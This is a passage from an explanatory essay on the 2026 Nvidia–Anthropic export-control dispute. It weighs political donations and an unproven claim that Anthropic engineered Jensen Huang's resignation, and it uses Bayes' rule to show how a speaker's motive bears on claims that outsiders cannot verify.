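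Nvidia's donation could reach the decision-maker more directly than Anthropic's. Trump approved the H200 sales himself, and the ballroom was his own project. Anthropic gave to a group that tries to elect sympathetic legislators, who then have to persuade hundreds of colleagues. Nvidia's donation therefore raises more concern about improper influence, but its timing alone does not settle whether there was any. The White House's October 2025 list of ballroom donors also included Amazon and Microsoft, and the administration still opposed the GAIN AI Act, which both companies supported.

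### The claim that Anthropic arranged Huang's removal

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. The next day, the Chinese columnist 宋 (2026) alleged in *Anthropic，围猎黄仁勋的幕后黑手* ("Anthropic, the Hidden Hand Behind the Hunt for Jensen Huang") that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had very probably engineered the resignation. 宋 cites three events in August 2025: someone in Silicon Valley urged two New York Times reporters to investigate Megaspeed, an intelligence report about Huang began circulating in the government, and Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that included former intelligence officials.

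The column bases its claim that Anthropic was behind the tip on unnamed people in the industry and a process of elimination, reasoning that few other companies could have supplied information to both reporters and officials. This overlooks many people who had the knowledge or the motive. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so its own staff knew of the suspicions before the alleged tip. Competing chip companies, officials and former Megaspeed employees might also have talked. The advisory council is public and shows that Anthropic wanted influence in Washington, but it has no known connection with the reporting on Huang.

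Both sides of the dispute had a commercial stake in export policy. In April 2025, Anthropic called for stronger chip export controls and described smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Nvidia stood to lose sales in China under tighter controls, and it took a $4.5 billion charge after the US restricted exports of its H20 chip that month. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, whose access to advanced chips the controls would limit. These interests give reason to scrutinize each company's arguments, but they don't show that either company was wrong about the policy.

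*Did Anthropic Oust Jensen Huang?* (Khan, 2026) examined Anthropic's $40 million of gifts and its lobbying records, and also found that a coordinated ouster was unproven. The spending is evidence of a campaign for export controls, but no known payment connects that campaign to Nvidia's board or the investigation of Huang.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public, and Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* that the resignation had strained investors' belief in the wider AI story. A company planning Huang's removal would have had good reason to wait. However, Olson reports that Anthropic's shares fell when Huang returned while other technology shares rose. Investors may therefore have thought his absence helped Anthropic, though that would not show that the company caused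 it.

There is much better evidence of outside pressure for Huang's return. According to a report in The Information, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Trump phoned into the board meeting before the board reinstated Huang. The attorney general had told Trump that there was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the board voted unanimously. Trump has said openly that he pushed for Huang's return.

As of early December 2026, no named witness, message or payment supporting the allegation against Anthropic had become public. Congress has demanded Nvidia's records, which may show who spoke to its directors before they accepted the resignation.

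### What a motive can and cannot show

Rejecting a claim because the speaker profits from it, without checking the claim, is a fallacy. The H20's memory speed and Huawei's production are the same whether Anthropic or Nvidia cites them. In this dispute, rejecting claims on those grounds would also rule out nearly everyone who knew the subject well, since all the main companies had money at stake.

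Motive does affect how far to trust a claim that outsiders cannot check. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

If a company would make a claim 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, hearing the claim raises the odds that it is true by only about 6%. A damaging admission is much stronger evidence. If a company would make one 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, hearing it multiplies the odds by 30.

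Outsiders can't verify Nvidia's assurance that it would never deprive American customers unless the company opens its order books. They also can't check the results of Anthropic's private national-security tests. Some of the most useful testimony in the dispute came from people speaking against their company's interest, including Amy Hood on Microsoft's shortage of power, Chhabra on China's electricity supply and Huang on smuggling.
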